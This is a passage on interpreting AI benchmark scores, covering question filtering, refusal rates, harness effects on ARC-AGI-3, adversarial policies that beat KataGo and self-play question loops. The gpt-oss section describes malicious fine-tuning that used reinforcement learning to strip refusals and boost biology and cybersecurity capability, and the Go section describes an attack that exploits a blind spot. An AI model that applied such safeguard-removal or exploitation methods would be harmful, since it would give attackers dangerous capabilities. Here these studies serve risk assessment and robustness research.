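Later models were not used to filter the questions, and they score much higher. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, and puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Most of the rise must be real improvement on these questions or familiarity with them, since the exam's developers have published them. Judging by Grok 2, not having been used in the filter can account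 for only a few points.

Scores near the top of the scale will be hard to interpret. From an expert audit of 200 sampled questions, conducted after an earlier round of corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the official answers. The figure was about 18% for a group of questions in biology, chemistry and health. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, and Phan and colleagues attribute some of the disputes to reviewers who missed an obscure but decisive source. But this kind of filter probably collects wrong answers, which a model can't be expected to reproduce.

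### SimpleQA and the effect of a milder filter

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote them. The writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

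SimpleQA's filter, which keeps a question if at least one of four answers is wrong, is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right, the question passes with probability $1-0.5^4\approx0.94$. If the filter required all four answers to be wrong, that probability would be $0.5^4\approx0.06$. SimpleQA's filter mostly removes questions that the models answer correctly nearly every time.

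GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly at launch, and o1-preview 42.7%. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, so the questions were evidently hard for other models too. The check can't rule out a smaller bias against OpenAI's models, however, because Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 38.0%, but Claude may have attempted the easier ones.

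Many developers now use SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy on it of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Differences in willingness to answer have continued to affect these scores. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the test on many models, and its *SimpleQA Verified* reports that, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction not to abstain and retired the scores measured without one. It chose the wording by trying nine versions on 12 models.

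The old scores estimate how often a model will correctly answer a user's plain question. For that user, a refusal is often better than a confident mistake, and Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA partly to reward models for recognising what they don't know. Epoch wanted to know how many of the facts each model could produce, which the new scores estimate better because the bare question put cautious models at a disadvantage.

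### Bringing out the most a model can do

Epoch's instruction is a mild form of *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI went much further in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and retrain it, so a test of the released version can miss what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards.

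Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for biology and a computer terminal for cybersecurity.

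The released model scored zero on a test about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused every question. That score reflects how the model responds to a user who asks such questions directly, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows. After the retraining, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, though the improvement could be due to chance, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the browser was seldom useful for them, so there was less for the retraining to improve.

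The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests and on all of its cybersecurity tests. The two models did about equally well on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

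Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. This probably made gpt-oss look stronger relative to them, so the comparison was a cautious way to test whether the model would let attackers do more than they already could. It would be a poor way to show that gpt-oss was the most capable open model.

The term "worst-case" also overstates what the method can establish. Like a failed search for attacks, retraining that yields little improvement shows only what one team achieved with one budget. Wallace and colleagues tried several other techniques in cybersecurity, none of which added more than four percentage points, but they list reasons someone else might do better, including larger training sets, better tools and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what gpt-oss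 can do, though a much higher and more useful one than the released model's score.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

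The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses a long history into a summary. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort.

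| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in their columns. At maximum effort, changing the harness raises the score by about 36 points. The higher-scoring harness also cost less at every effort level, partly because the model had to work out the game afresh less often.

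OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for the second kind of harness two months earlier. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to work with both features and uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product.

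By this argument, the harness adapted to the model is also the more faithful one, since it reproduces how customers use the model. The 99.9% is therefore valid evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do in these games with the memory features that OpenAI sells alongside it.

The 62.7% can be used to compare models under one set of conditions. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. But a common harness doesn't handicap every model equally. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more without it than a model that never had access to its earlier reasoning, so a different common harness might change the gaps between models, or even their order.

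The worst mistake is to compare two models' scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which the outlet had also printed. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra's lead is still very large, but it is 54.9 points rather than 92.1. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't properly comparable with the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games, while ARC Prize measured Astra on a separate set that it doesn't publish in full.

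A harness can also add abilities that the model lacks by itself. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### An opponent trained to beat a Go program

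In board games, the opponent is part of the test. A program's rating normally comes from games against other strong players who are trying to play well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human professional.

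The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Typically, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned it and used it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

These results are impossible to describe with an ordinary rating. In the Elo system, used for chess and Go, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

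$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

The attacker's skill works only on opponents with a particular weakness, so it can't easily beat every human player. The formula predicts that it could, because a score of 97% corresponds to $d\approx604$, which would put the attacker some 600 points above a superhuman program. Using a single rating assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will do at least as well against a weaker one.

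Whether KataGo is "superhuman" therefore depends on what the word means. KataGo is still much better than any person at an ordinary game of Go, and the weakness matters very little to a professional who uses it to analyse ordinary games. But a human can beat it, and it misses some dangers that a good human player would see. The attack also shows that a system can win a very large number of games against strong players and still have an undiscovered serious weakness, because good players have no reason to try a strategy that would fail against other good players.

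KataGo's low score against a trained opponent doesn't make it a weak player, but anyone who entered it in a tournament for money after the trick became public would have to plan for opponents who knew the trick.

The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-built positions that showed the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but a newly trained attacker beat each defended program in most games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, so the defended programs seem to have learned to recognise particular versions of the trick rather than the general danger.

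Go is in some respects a favourable case for defence against adversaries, because the rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and a program can play millions of practice games. Defence is difficult even in Go, which is a reason to doubt that a model's high average score in a less orderly field would hold up against someone who studied its mistakes.

### Question writers that learn alongside the solver

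Researchers have also used the attacker-and-target method to teach reasoning, with one model writing problems and another solving them. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described in 2025, starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver, and no human-written problems. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each of them several times. Let $\hat p$ be the share of those answers that match the most common one. Apart from penalties for repetition and bad format, the Challenger's reward is

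$$r = 1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

which is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions that the Solver finds neither easy nor hopeless. The system then freezes the Challenger, keeps its questions of middling difficulty, and trains the Solver to give the most common answer to each. Both steps then repeat.

Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times and gets 12 five times, 15 three times and other numbers twice. The system records 12 as the correct answer. If the true answer is 15, the next round of training will reward the Solver for wrongly answering 12.

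Wrong labels became more common as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked samples with GPT-4o and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The design makes some decline likely, because it selects questions on which the Solver's answers vary, and the Solver's most common answer is least reliable on those questions. AFLite tended to keep disputed examples for a similar reason.

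The questions from the loop would make a very bad exam. On the third round's questions, a perfect mathematician would score only 63%, while a model that repeated all of the Solver's mistakes would score 100%. The Solver's agreement during training is no better a measure of progress than the success rate in attacker-target training, because the Challenger's reward pushes that agreement towards 50%.

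Huang and colleagues therefore measured progress on existing benchmarks that neither model had written. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained an average of about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. Training on partly wrong labels evidently helped, at least for three rounds, but the improvement could be measured only on these outside benchmarks.

Other systems get their answers from something more reliable than a vote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves programming tasks, and a computer can run the code to check the result. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver that rely on an external search system. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge, which may catch some mistakes but isn't an independent check on the other two roles because it develops with them.

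Correct answers solve only part of the problem, because the model that writes the questions still determines what they cover. The solver could become excellent at the kinds of programming puzzle that this model often produces and learn little about other kinds. To detect this, a tester needs questions from outside the loop that cover the whole subject, and has to keep them out of both models' training.
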